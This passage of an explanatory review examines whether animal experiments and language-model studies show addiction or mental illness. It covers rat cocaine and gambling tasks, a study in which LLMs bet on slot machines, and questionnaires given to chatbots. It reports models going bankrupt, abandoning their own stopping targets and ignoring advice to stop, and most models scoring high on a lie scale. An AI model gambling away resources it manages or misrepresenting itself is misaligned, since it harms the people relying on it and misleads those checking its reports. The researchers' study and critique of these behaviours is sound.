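In most of these experiments, the rat had little to do besides take the drug. It could sleep, groom or press a lever that had no effect. Ahmed therefore asks whether its drug-taking is a symptom of addiction or an expected response to a lack of choice.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, his group let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. A rat could press one for an infusion of cocaine or the other for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and saccharin has no nutritional value, yet most of them chose the sweet water. They still preferred it after the researchers raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to just below the level that causes convulsions. Rats that had spent weeks taking more and more cocaine made the same choice. In later experiments, rats valued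 the two equally only when the sweet water required about seven times as many lever presses as the cocaine. Yet rats readily took cocaine when nothing else was available, as *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* also reports.

Over five years, 16 of 184 rats (8.7%) preferred cocaine. The share stayed near 10% regardless of how much cocaine the rats had taken before. Ahmed suggests that these few may correspond to the minority of human users who become addicted, and that the other rats are resilient. The procedure doesn't limit the size of the minority in advance, which he considers an advantage over the three criteria.

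Ahmed also suggests that a rat that gives up cocaine for sweet water might be an addicted rat responding to treatment. Some clinics give cocaine addicts vouchers for goods or activities when they abstain, and this is one of the most effective psychosocial treatments available. He concludes that the experiments cannot yet show whether such a rat is addicted. The shock test is ambiguous in the same way, because a rat that stops taking the drug when punished may never have been addicted, or may have been addicted but deterred.

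Other researchers reply that the preference depends on the conditions of the choice. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an early experiment in which rhesus monkeys had to choose between cocaine and their only source of food. They chose cocaine almost exclusively for eight days and lost 6 to 10% of their body weight. According to *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, changing the dose or the effort required, or delaying the nondrug reward, can overcome rats' preference for that reward.

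These replies are good reasons not to treat 8.7% as a fact about rats in general, since a different dose or effort requirement might have produced a different figure. But they don't justify the old inference from drug-taking to addiction. If anything, they confirm that an animal's drug use depends heavily on what else it can have and how much work each option takes.

The match with human rates of addiction is weak evidence, because the estimates vary so widely that many small minorities would seem to match. The estimates for rats run from 8.7% to 20%. For people, *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats* gives 16 to 17% of everyone who has ever used cocaine, while Ahmed gives under 10% within two years. The finding that rats which come to prefer cocaine to food also show other addiction-like behaviors is more informative, because it connects Ahmed's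 approach with the one he criticizes.

### The nine criteria for gambling disorder

Gambling disorder is the only condition without a drug that the current diagnostic manual, DSM-5, places among the addictive disorders. Hynes, Bowden-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap for transformative translational research on gambling disorder in the UK*, go through its nine criteria and ask which of them an animal could meet. The criteria are that a person:

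- needs to bet increasing amounts to feel the desired excitement
- becomes restless or irritable when cutting down or stopping
- has repeatedly failed to control, reduce or stop gambling
- gambles to escape problems or relieve distress
- often returns another day after losing, to get even
- is preoccupied with gambling
- lies to conceal how much they gamble
- has endangered or lost a relationship, job or opportunity because of gambling
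- relies on others for money when gambling has left them desperate

A diagnosis of gambling disorder requires at least four of the diagnostic criteria. Only a few of these criteria could show up in a record of someone's bets. The others concern the person's mood, relationships, finances and attempts to stop, so even for a human gambler, the bets alone would not usually be enough for a diagnosis.

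Hynes and colleagues think that three of the nine criteria can't be modeled in rodents, at least for now. Preoccupation is a mental state that people have to report, nobody knows whether rats feel the shame that leads gamblers to lie, and rats don't have money to borrow. The other six could in principle have counterparts in animals, but no existing task captures more than three, so no rat has come close to a diagnosis.

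### Rats that gamble

In an early experiment on animal "gambling" from 1987, pigeons could peck one button 30 times for guaranteed food or another 10 times for a 50% chance of food. Some preferred the risky button, but they had nothing to lose, since the experimenters also fed them between sessions.

The *rat gambling task*, which two groups introduced in 2009, is now the standard. A rat chooses among four holes, each of which sometimes delivers food and sometimes a time-out during which the rat can't earn any. The holes with the largest rewards also carry the greatest risk of long time-outs, so a rat earns the most food by choosing small rewards. Most rats favor the large rewards at first and then learn to choose the small ones, but a minority never do.

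The rat task is adapted from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks with different gains and penalties. People with gambling disorder do poorly on it, but so do people with alcohol or drug addiction. Hynes and colleagues accept that addicted people make worse decisions under uncertainty, but they argue that this doesn't make a test of such decisions a model of gambling. They quote a similar warning from one of the rat task's creators.

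The rat gambling task differs from compulsive gambling in two main ways. First, in the usual version of the task, rats train with fixed odds until they know them, whereas real gamblers mostly don't know their odds. In people, tests with unknown odds predict problem gambling, but tests with known odds do not. Second, compulsive gambling means continuing despite ruinous losses, but a rat that chooses badly only misses food it might have earned and never loses food it already has.

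The *rat slot machine task* looks more like casino gambling. Three lights come on in various combinations. If all three are lit, the rat can respond for food, but responding to any other combination brings a time-out. Rats respond almost as often to two lights as to three, much as gamblers are encouraged by a near miss such as two cherries and a bell. But the rats may just have trouble telling two lights from three. Near misses are also supposed to make players gamble more or faster, and the two-light trials did not have this effect. Hynes and colleagues accept that the task has relatively good face validity, but they give this resemblance little weight.

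Hynes and colleagues think more highly of the *loss-chasing task*. A rat responds at a hole that delivers food 70% of the time. After a loss, it can accept a four-second time-out or make another response that has an even chance of canceling the time-out or doubling it. They say the task has good construct validity because it captures the behavior it was designed to capture. That is the sense of construct validity used for tests, and it doesn't establish that rats chase losses for the same reasons as gamblers. Those reasons are not fully understood even in people. The diagnostic criterion also refers to returning on another day, but the task measures a choice made seconds after a loss.

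### What naltrexone shows

The most direct evidence against the rat gambling task as a model of gambling disorder comes from drug studies. A 2023 review of clinical trials found that only naltrexone and nalmefene, which both act on the brain's opioid receptors, helped patients with the disorder more than a placebo. Naltrexone has little or no effect in the rat task. Drugs that act on dopamine change rats' choices considerably, but the one available clinical study of antipsychotics, most of which block dopamine, had disappointing results. So the task seems to give a false negative for a treatment that works and a false positive for a kind of drug that doesn't. Willner's criterion of predictive validity is meant to exclude both errors.

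This case is weaker than it sounds. Hynes and colleagues also count it against the task that the antidepressant citalopram leaves rats' choices unchanged. But the 2023 review found that antidepressants of this type work no better than placebo in patients, so the rats' response matches the patients'. Because the only two effective drugs work in similar ways, nobody can yet test whether a model responds to diverse treatments, as Willner required. For now, a failure to respond to naltrexone is a reason to doubt a model of gambling disorder, but a response would be only weak evidence that the model is valid.

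Hynes and colleagues propose building new tasks around a theory of compulsion. They suggest that after long play the machine's lights and sounds become rewarding, and eventually gambling itself does too, so people keep starting again with little interest in the money. To test this, a rat would have to press one lever for a long time to earn a chance to gamble at another. If the theory is right, blocking dopamine receptors in a part of the striatum involved in habits should reduce the rat's efforts to reach the game but not its play once the game begins. That result would be evidence about the cause of the behavior, which the existing tasks don't establish.

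### A rat at a touchscreen

A recent rat model of gaming disorder raises similar problems. *Animal models relevant to digital technology-based disorders* (Tam and Becker, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Casile and colleagues trained rats for five weeks to touch a white circle on a screen for a drop of strawberry yogurt. The rats then had ten minutes in which they could explore the screen or another rat. Trained females spent more than half of their exploration time at the screen rather than with a male, whereas untrained rats ignored the screen. In a final session without yogurt, the trained rats touched the circle more often than before. These results resemble two symptoms of gaming disorder, preoccupation with games and continued play without any benefit.

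Tam and Becker offer a simpler explanation for the extra touching. Animals commonly respond more vigorously at first when an expected reward doesn't arrive, and the unrewarded session lasted only ten minutes. The trained rats may also have preferred the screen because touching the circle still produced yogurt during the choice tests. They were in effect choosing between yogurt and company, while the untrained rats had never learned that touching the screen produced yogurt. Tam and Becker recommend training some rats with no reward and others with a flash of light in place of food. If only the yogurt group keeps returning to the screen, the "game" probably has little to do with the behavior.

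### Five tests for any subject

Researchers can apply five tests from this work to any subject whose behavior looks like addiction. Each test needs a control for a more ordinary explanation of the behavior.

A test of *persistence despite harm* needs a harm that would normally deter the subject. Hynes and colleagues warn that a shock can become attractive if it reliably comes before a reward, and that opiates dull the pain of shocks. An experimenter should therefore check that the same penalty deters the same subject from other activities. The test may also need more than one short session. *Sex-Specific patterns of vulnerability to alcohol addiction-like behaviors in rats* describes adding repeated sessions of punished drinking because a single ten-minute session might not reveal differences between individuals.

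To show *loss of control over time*, researchers have to compare a subject with its own earlier behavior. In the 2004 study, the rats that relapsed most had at first used cocaine much as the others did. A player who bets recklessly from the first round has not lost control in this sense, and may never have understood the odds.

Testing for *preference over alternatives* requires offering the rat another worthwhile reward, ideally at several levels of required effort. A strong preference alone does not show addiction. Most of Ahmed's rats would work several times as hard for saccharin-sweetened water as for cocaine, but researchers have not concluded that the rats were addicted to saccharin.

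*Individual differences in vulnerability* should appear among subjects with the same exposure. If every subject behaves the same way, the situation alone may explain the behavior, as it did for the thirsty monkeys. The evidence is stronger if researchers don't fix the size of the vulnerable group in advance and if a trait they measured beforehand, such as impulsivity, predicts which subjects will be in it.

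*Relapse* is a return to the behavior after a period without it. In the usual animal procedure, researchers withhold the drug until the animal stops pressing the lever, then present a cue that revives the pressing. Hynes and colleagues consider this a poor model of gambling, because gamblers keep playing even though they lose most of the time. People usually stop when the consequences become too severe or the money runs out. A better test would be to keep a subject away from the game for a while and see whether it then works harder to get back to it. Relapse also requires something to carry over from the earlier play. A language model with fixed weights and an empty context retains nothing from its last game, so its play in the next game is not a relapse.

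## Do the slot-machine experiments show gambling addiction in language models?

Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Among the studies of emotion and mental illness in language models, they judged the slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues to be the closest to an animal experiment. Like a rat at a lever, the model acts, sees the outcome and acts again. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, Lee and colleagues also test several simpler explanations of the results.

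The model starts each game with $100. In each round it either bets or stops, and the game ends when it stops or runs out of money. A bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a $10 bet returns $9 on average. A player who wants to keep as much money as possible should therefore stop without betting.

Six models played the game. Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, are available only through their developers' services, while Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B have public weights. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its bet, from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues also added up to five lines to the prompt, in every possible combination: an instruction for the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximize its reward, a suggestion that a hidden pattern might exist, the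 payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 conditions (32 prompt combinations under two betting rules).

### How the study measures reckless betting

All three of the study's indices use the bet as a share of the model's current balance. *Betting aggression* is the average share over a game. *Extreme betting* is the fraction of rounds in which the model bets at least half of its balance. *Loss chasing* is the average relative increase in the share after a loss. If the share is s in the losing round and s′ in the next, that loss contributes (s′ − s)/s to the average, or zero if the share fell.

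Suppose a player with $100 bets $10, loses, and bets $10 again. The share of the balance being bet rises from 10% (10/100) to 11.1% (10/90). The loss-chasing index records this as an 11% increase, although the player bet the same amount both times. In general, a player who bets a share s of the balance, loses, and repeats the bet scores s/(1 − s), so larger bets score higher even when the amount never changes.

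After a single loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by 58% on average when they chose their bets, compared with 10% under the fixed $10 bet. Lee and colleagues know that the index can rise simply because a loss shrinks the balance, so they describe it as a measure of exposure to risk rather than of deliberate escalation. But the fixed bet is a poor baseline, because losing a small bet shrinks the balance only slightly. If a player with $100 bets $37, loses, and bets $37 again, the share rises by 59% even though the bet hasn't changed.

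Models also bet a larger share of their balance after a win, by 28% on average. An unchanged bet can't explain this, since a win makes it a smaller share of the balance. Ordinary variation still could, because the index counts increases and ignores decreases. A player who randomly picks a share of 10% or 20% each round doubles it a quarter of the time and so scores 25%, whether it wins or loses. Reporting both increases and decreases, in dollars as well as in shares, would give a much better idea of how often the models chased their losses.

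### Bankruptcy and the freedom to change the bet

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bet | Bankrupt, chosen bet | Average rounds, fixed bet | Average rounds, chosen bet | Average chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.80 |
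| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.80 |

Part of this gap comes from the bet sizes each condition allows. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and a player who never quit would last 100 rounds on average. With the fixed bet, the models typically stopped after two to nine rounds, so they had little opportunity to go bankrupt. A player who may bet $100 can lose everything in the first round, and 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies came from a single large opening bet.

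Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same maximum bet under both rules. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini either had to bet the maximum every round or could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over the three models, letting them choose raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points when the maximum was $10, by 37 at $30, by 22 at $50 and by 45 at $70. The models bet less per round when they could choose, so larger bets don't explain the difference.

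Requiring every bet to be $70 did make some models play less. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games under this rule and never bet again after losing its first bet. Gemini allows a cleaner comparison because it bet in all 50 games under each rule. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed $70 bet and in 62% when it could bet less.

Another experiment gave LLaMA increasing control over its bets. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when the rules set the bet at $70, 5% when it could choose a bet of up to $70 at the start but had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. Raising the maximum to $100 did not increase the rate further (80%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new bet after a loss, which is when a gambler would chase losses.

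The experiment shows that being able to revise the bet makes the difference, but chasing losses may not be the reason. A player who has lost $70 under the fixed rule has $30 left and must either quit or stake all of it. A player who can revise the bet can also carry on with a smaller one. When LLaMA could revise its bet, it staked only $31 on average but played 16 rounds instead of one or two, and it always bet again after its first loss. Long play at modest stakes is enough to bankrupt most players in a losing game. Letting the model lower its bet after a loss but never raise it would separate the two explanations. If LLaMA still went bankrupt in most games, the cause would be failing to quit rather than chasing.

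These results also depend heavily on the prompt. The comparison with equal maximum bets used a prompt with all five added lines. Without any of those lines, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

### When a large bet is the best bet

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of goals in a second game, where the model chooses each round to quit or make one of three investments. The investments pay 9 times the stake with a 10% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, and 1.8 times with a 50% chance, so each loses 10% on average. Telling models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and made them choose the riskiest investment more often. Telling them to maximize their reward had no such effect. The increase in bankruptcy came almost entirely from the four closed models.

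A perfectly calculating player with a target would also take large risks, so this behavior doesn't necessarily show a loss of self-control. Suppose a player at the slot machine has $100 and wants $300. Betting everything at once succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 8.4% for betting $10 at a time until the money reaches $300 or runs out.

The reason is that the player loses an average of ten cents per dollar bet. In a fair game, the average final balance equals the starting balance however the player bets. This follows from the optional stopping theorem, which *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) applies to a player with a target. At this slot machine, the average final balance is $100 minus a tenth of the average total amount bet. The all-in player bets $100 in total and ends with $90 on average, from a 30% chance of $300. The cautious player makes about 74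 bets totaling about $740, loses about $74 and ends with about $26 on average.

No strategy can do better than 30%. Losing all the money requires at least $100 in losing bets, and winning $200 at this payout requires at least $100 in winning bets. So a player who ends with nothing or with $300 must have bet at least $100, which is exactly what the all-in player bets. Quitting in between doesn't help, because the player then misses the target. In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that going all in like this, called *bold play*, is optimal in a broad class of losing games.

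Bold play can explain why setting a target leads to more bankruptcy, since even the best possible player goes bankrupt 70% of the time with a $300 target. It can also explain the preference for the riskiest investment, which requires the smallest stake to reach a distant target. Gemini's large opening bets fit this strategy fairly well.

The other models mostly did not play boldly. Claude made about 27 bets per game and LLaMA about 28, with an average bet of less than about a fifth of the starting balance. Making many small bets is close to the worst way to reach a high target. Bold play also does not explain bankruptcies in games where the prompt mentioned no target and the model set none.

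It also doesn't explain raising the target during play. A player who wanted $300 should stop after reaching it. If the player then aims for $900, they have to win another 30% gamble, so the chance of getting from $100 to $900 is only 9%. In one game GPT-4o-mini had $200 and decided to aim for at least $500, to "provide a substantial buffer for future rounds". When the prompt asked for a target, models raised a target they had stated outright in 25 to 37% of games. The rate was about zero without that request, but a player without a target can't raise one. When Lee and colleagues counted only increases made after a model had reached its target, they still found more with the goal prompt in all four closed models.

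This is the study's best evidence of something like poor self-control, because the model abandons a stopping rule it set itself. But it is not enough for a diagnosis. Raising a target is not among the nine criteria for gambling disorder, though Lee and colleagues draw on a wider clinical literature about self-control.

### What the prompts suggested

Half of the slot-machine prompts told the model that a hidden pattern might exist. A player who believes this has a reason to keep betting, even after losing money. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, the hint describes the false belief under study, and the reasoning that Lee and colleagues scored as an illusion of control was most prominent in the games with the hint.

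The hint matters less for the bankruptcy rates, because the lines about targets and rewards raised them more. Lee and colleagues also counted talk of patterns in games without the hint. When models could choose their bets, such talk became more common in four of them, by 1 to 8 percentage points. It became less common in Gemini and LLaMA, the two models that went bankrupt most often. A belief in patterns is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the bankruptcies.

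Another weakness of the evidence from the models' stated reasoning is that a word search can count replies that reject loss-chasing. Lee and colleagues searched the replies for expressions such as "recover" and "win back", and found more loss-chasing language in five of the six models when they could choose their bets. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it might be tempted to recover its losses faster but warned that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds". They note that no human raters have validated the search.

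A simpler explanation is that some models did not realize that the game loses money on average. Prompts that stated both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of added lines. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. With a maximum bet of $70, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero, so a sentence of advice was apparently enough to fix the problem in these two models. LLaMA's rate fell only from 82% to 47%, so it often kept playing after being told that stopping was best. That is more like compulsion, but a small model may also just be bad at following advice.

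The prompt can greatly change how long a model gambles. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character had $10,000 and instructions to preserve wealth, and played 1.1 rounds on average. The poor character had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks, and played 37.4 rounds out of a possible 50. Dubedy interprets this as consistent with prospect theory, which predicts that people take more risks when they feel they are behind. That is possible, but the difference could also come from the starting balances or from the instructions, which encouraged caution in the rich character and risk in the poor one.

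Dubedy also asked the model to name its emotional state each round. On a machine with a 35% chance of winning, the poor character called itself cautious and its strategy risk-seeking 302 times. If a cautious state controlled the bets, this combination should be rare. Such labels are weak evidence about what drives a model's play, as are statements about needing to win money back.

### Inside two of the models

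Lee and colleagues also tested whether the internal activity of Gemma and LLaMA just before each decision could predict their scores on the betting indices. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activity into separate features. They tested the predictions on new games and removed the effects of the balance and the number of rounds played. At the slot machine, the features accounted for 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's betting aggression and 11% of LLaMA's. The signal is real but weak, and a rule fitted to one type of game did not work on another.

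A signal that predicts the bets need not cause them, and adding the predictive pattern to the models' activity left their bets unchanged. Lee and colleagues then built a different pattern by subtracting the average activity in rounds with unusually small bets from the average in rounds with unusually large ones. Adding this pattern raised both models' bets by more than random patterns did. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21% to 16%.

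This is evidence of a cause inside the model, which the betting records alone could not provide. But it is evidence only of a cause of large bets, and any player that chooses its bets, including a prudent investor, must have something inside that determines their size. To connect this cause with addiction, researchers would have to show that it also affects other parts of the disorder, such as raising targets.

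One of their experiments comes close to such a test. They took patterns associated with risky behavior in three games, the third a roulette-like wheel, and tested whether each pattern changed Gemma's behavior in the other games as well as its own. They predicted the direction of ten effects and decided beforehand that eight correct predictions would count as a pass. Seven were correct, one short of a pass. All three misses involved the wheel, which Gemma already spun in 82% of rounds, leaving little room for an increase. That may well explain the misses, but a pass mark is set in advance to prevent such allowances afterward.

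Some of the successful predictions also fit poorly with the idea of a general state of addiction. The pattern that made Gemma bet more at the slot machine made it choose risky investments less often, and the pattern for risky investments lowered its slot-machine bets. Lee and colleagues had predicted both results from the angles between the patterns. But if Gemma had one addiction-like state behind its gambling, strengthening that state should have increased both kinds of risk-taking.

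### Newer models and human players

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and most are small or inexpensive versions. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the slot-machine experiment with models from 2026. The nearest evidence is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which had five newer models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League soccer season. Each model went through the season five times, with data on past matches and tools to build its own forecasts.

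The benchmark is named after the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of their money a player should bet to maximize long-run growth. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b times the stake, the share is (bp − (1 − p))/b. At Lee and colleagues' slot machine, p is 0.3 and b is 2, so the share is −5%, which means the player should not bet. In soccer betting, the decision to bet depends on whether the player's forecasts are better than the bookmaker's odds.

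Every model lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never went bankrupt, and some of their runs show the opposite of loss chasing. In one run, Claude cut its bets after a series of losses. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season. It couldn't stop betting entirely because the rules required at least one bet on every matchday.

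The bankruptcies in this experiment had ordinary causes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of the Kelly formula but never managed to use it because it kept making formatting errors in its tool calls. It ended one run by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Anyone who saw only the betting record might mistake this for a gambler's last desperate bet.

Soccer betting differs too much from playing a slot machine for these results to show that newer models lack the behavior Lee and colleagues found. The results do show that a model can lose for a whole season without raising its bets, at least when it has tools and a clear goal of growing its money.

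A comparison with people would be just as useful as one with newer models. Lee and colleagues compare models under different conditions, but they tested no human players. People without a gambling disorder also sometimes raise their bets after losses, so the researchers would need to give the same game to healthy volunteers and to patients and see which group the models resemble. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares models with ordinary people on a different gambling task. When a choice involved both possible gains and possible losses, GPT-4 gambled about as often as people did, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not. A resemblance to people can therefore disappear from one version of a model to the next.

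### The slot machine on the five addiction tests

The study has partial evidence of *persistence despite harm*. LLaMA kept betting through repeated losses, and in nearly half of its games it went bankrupt after being told that stopping was best. The test also requires evidence that the harm normally deters the player. The study has some, since LLaMA bet again after only 18% of first losses when the bet was fixed at $70. But those losses were larger than the losses it kept betting after when it could choose its bets. It's also unclear whether losing play money harms a language model in the way that a shock harms a rat.

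The evidence for *loss of control over time* is weaker. Within a game, LLaMA's bets grew as a share of its balance, and they grew more steeply when it chose the bet size than when the size was fixed. Part of this growth is again the mechanical effect of a shrinking balance. A single game is also short, and no model played in a controlled way for a long period before losing control. Gemini's ruinous opening bets don't show a change over time because there was no earlier play to compare them with.

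Lee and colleagues did not test *preference over alternatives*. The model could only bet or stop, and stopping ended the game. Ahmed's objection to experiments in which a rat can only take cocaine or do nothing also applies here. Chatbots have also learned to continue the task they are given, so the model may keep betting because the prompt offers no other task. A better experiment would let the model leave the slot machine for paid work, such as solving arithmetic problems, and vary how much the work pays.

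On *individual differences*, the models appear to differ widely in vulnerability, with bankruptcy rates from 5% to 72% in the same game. But the study has only six individuals, because games played by one model are repeated runs of the same weights, and the six differ in size, training and developer. Their order also changes with the game. LLaMA had the highest bankruptcy rate at the slot machine and one of the lowest in the investment game, at 7 to 11%, though the closed and open models were given somewhat different menus in that game. No trait measured beforehand predicted which models would go bankrupt, whereas impulsivity does predict vulnerability in rats.

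The models could not *relapse* in these experiments because nothing carried over from one game to the next. To test for relapse, researchers could train a model on the outcomes of its own bets, give it other work for a while, and then offer it the slot machine again in a new conversation. Comparing its betting with that of an identical copy, trained the same way on neutral tasks, would show how much of the betting came from having gambled before.

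## Can a clinical questionnaire measure anxiety or depression in a language model?

Claims that a language model is anxious or depressed usually rest on questionnaires rather than on choices such as bets. A common one is the GAD-7, which doctors use to screen patients for generalized anxiety disorder. It asks how often seven problems, such as uncontrollable worry, have bothered the person lately. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and totals of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. A chatbot can fill in the form, but the evidence that these totals measure anxiety comes entirely from people.

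### What gives a score its meaning in people

A useful test has to be reliable. Someone who takes it twice within a few days should get similar totals, and a reworded version should give much the same result. Answers to the items should also correlate, so that people who report more worry tend to report more restlessness too. Lin gives reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for established tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A test's correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can reach a correlation of at most 0.63, even with an outcome measured perfectly.

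A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A score of 10 on the GAD-7 is informative because researchers have compared many people's scores with clinicians' diagnoses. An anxiety score should also agree more with other anxiety tests than with tests of other traits, and it should predict relevant behavior, such as avoiding feared situations. People who tick "nearly every day" should do so because they remember a week of worry, not because they want time off work. Lin sorts such evidence into five sources: the content of the questions, the process behind the answers, the structure of the answers, their relations to other measures, and the consequences of using the score.

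A test can also work differently in different groups. Suppose nurses on night shifts are no more depressed than office workers but sleep badly because of their hours. A depression test with questions about sleep will give the nurses higher scores. When psychologists use a test with a new group, they therefore check for *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that it can't be assumed between people and language models. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires it before anyone compares a model's score directly with human scores. Without it, a score of "moderate anxiety" for a chatbot means only that a person who gave the same answers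 would score in that range.

These checks concern the construct validity of a test. They don't establish Willner's construct validity for a model of a disorder, because a questionnaire might accurately track some internal state of GPT-4 whose causes are nothing like a patient's. A chatbot might also share a process with anxious patients and still score zero because its developers trained it to deny having feelings.

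### Trauma narratives and a vacuum-cleaner manual

Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a total up to 37 indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety. The researchers put each item to GPT-4 in a separate prompt, told it to answer for its "current state", and shuffled the order of the answer options. With no other text in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 over five runs.

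They then placed a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, before every item. The five accounts described a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger, and a military trauma (an account used to train psychologists). The average score rose to 67.8, ranging from 61.6 after the accident account to 77.2, close to the maximum, after the military one.

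In the third condition, a relaxation exercise of similar length followed the trauma account. The exercises were based on mindfulness training for veterans. Across the 25 pairings of trauma and exercise, the average score fell to 44.4, still well above the starting point. The result depended heavily on the texts. Some pairings scored 31, about the same as at the start, while the military account followed by a sunset or winter exercise scored 70. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written specifically for chatbots, had an average of 35.6.

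Longer prompts might change the answers whatever they contain, so Ben-Zion and colleagues also tried two dull texts. They replaced the trauma account with a passage about two-chamber legislatures, which produced lower anxiety scores than any of the trauma accounts. They also replaced the relaxation exercise with part of a vacuum-cleaner manual, which lowered the scores less than any of the exercises did. Any text added after a trauma account might dilute the account's effect, but the exercises' larger effect suggests that their calming content mattered.

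Neither control deals with a simpler possibility, that GPT-4 was answering as the narrator. Its prompt contained a frightened person speaking in the first person, followed by the item "I am tense". A legislature and a vacuum cleaner have no feelings to report, so they leave this explanation untouched. A better control would tell the same story about somebody else, or state before each item that the narrator is a character and the question is about the AI system. If the score then dropped to its starting point, GPT-4 had probably been rating the narrator. (Researchers can also check whether other language models predict the scores from the texts alone.)

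Lin uses a conformity experiment to illustrate the general problem. A model may agree more often when a researcher writes "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?", but perhaps only because agreement tends to follow such sentences in its training text, not because of anything like a wish to belong. Studies of this kind use the model's answers both as the measure and as the result of the experiment. If the answers don't measure anxiety, a change in them can't show that the experiment induced any.

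### Twenty-two models and eleven questionnaires

Testing many models also makes it possible to check whether different questionnaires for the same trait pick out the same models. Fedorinina and colleagues gave 22 models several anxiety scales and several depression scales, all in Russian. The anxiety scales agreed moderately well, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.76. The depression scales agreed less, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.63, and only one pair had a statistically significant correlation. A real relationship can easily miss significance with so few models, but when correlations are this low, the choice of questionnaire can considerably change which model looks most depressed.

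Agreement among the anxiety scales is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their questions are so alike that a model that tends to choose middling answers would score above zero on all of them. A more demanding test is whether the anxiety scales agree more with each other than with scales for hostility or depression. This comparison matters for a model like GigaChat, from the Russian company Sber, which had the highest depression scores of all the models, among the highest neuroticism scores, and pronounced dark traits, the group that includes narcissism and Machiavellianism. GigaChat might have several separate problems, or it might tend to agree with whatever statement it reads, which would produce much of the same profile.

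Among the other models, Qwen3 scored highest on aggression and Machiavellianism, while GPT-6-Luna showed no symptoms of anxiety or depression and scored low on most of the hostile traits. The researchers ran each test repeatedly and at several settings of *temperature*, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Personality scores barely changed between runs, but anxiety and depression scores were the least stable. Fedorinina and colleagues note that symptoms are also less stable than personality in people, but the comparison is weak. People's symptoms change when something happens to them or inside them, whereas the models had the same weights and answered the same questions in every run. The differences between runs therefore look more like measurement error than changes of mood.

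One of the questionnaires includes a lie scale, which identifies people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on it. Fedorinina and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards safe and agreeable answers. They are probably right, but when a person gets such a score, a psychologist has reason to distrust the rest of their answers.

The models' explanations of their answers support the same conclusion, though they may not reflect how the models chose. Many models described constructing a balanced, hypothetical person. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it had no real self to base preferences on and was not allowed to lie, so it had answered "1" throughout. A clinician who saw only the total score could mistake it for a psychological profile.

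Fedorinina and colleagues also asked 15 people to take the tests and give them to the chatbot they regularly used. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's profile and their chatbot's ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. This might mean that chatbots adapt to their users, as the researchers suggest, but two strangers' profiles would often correlate too, because most people score high on certain scales and low on certain others. Comparing each chatbot's profile with other people's, as well as its own user's, would show how much of the resemblance is specific to that user.

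### Chatbots as therapy clients

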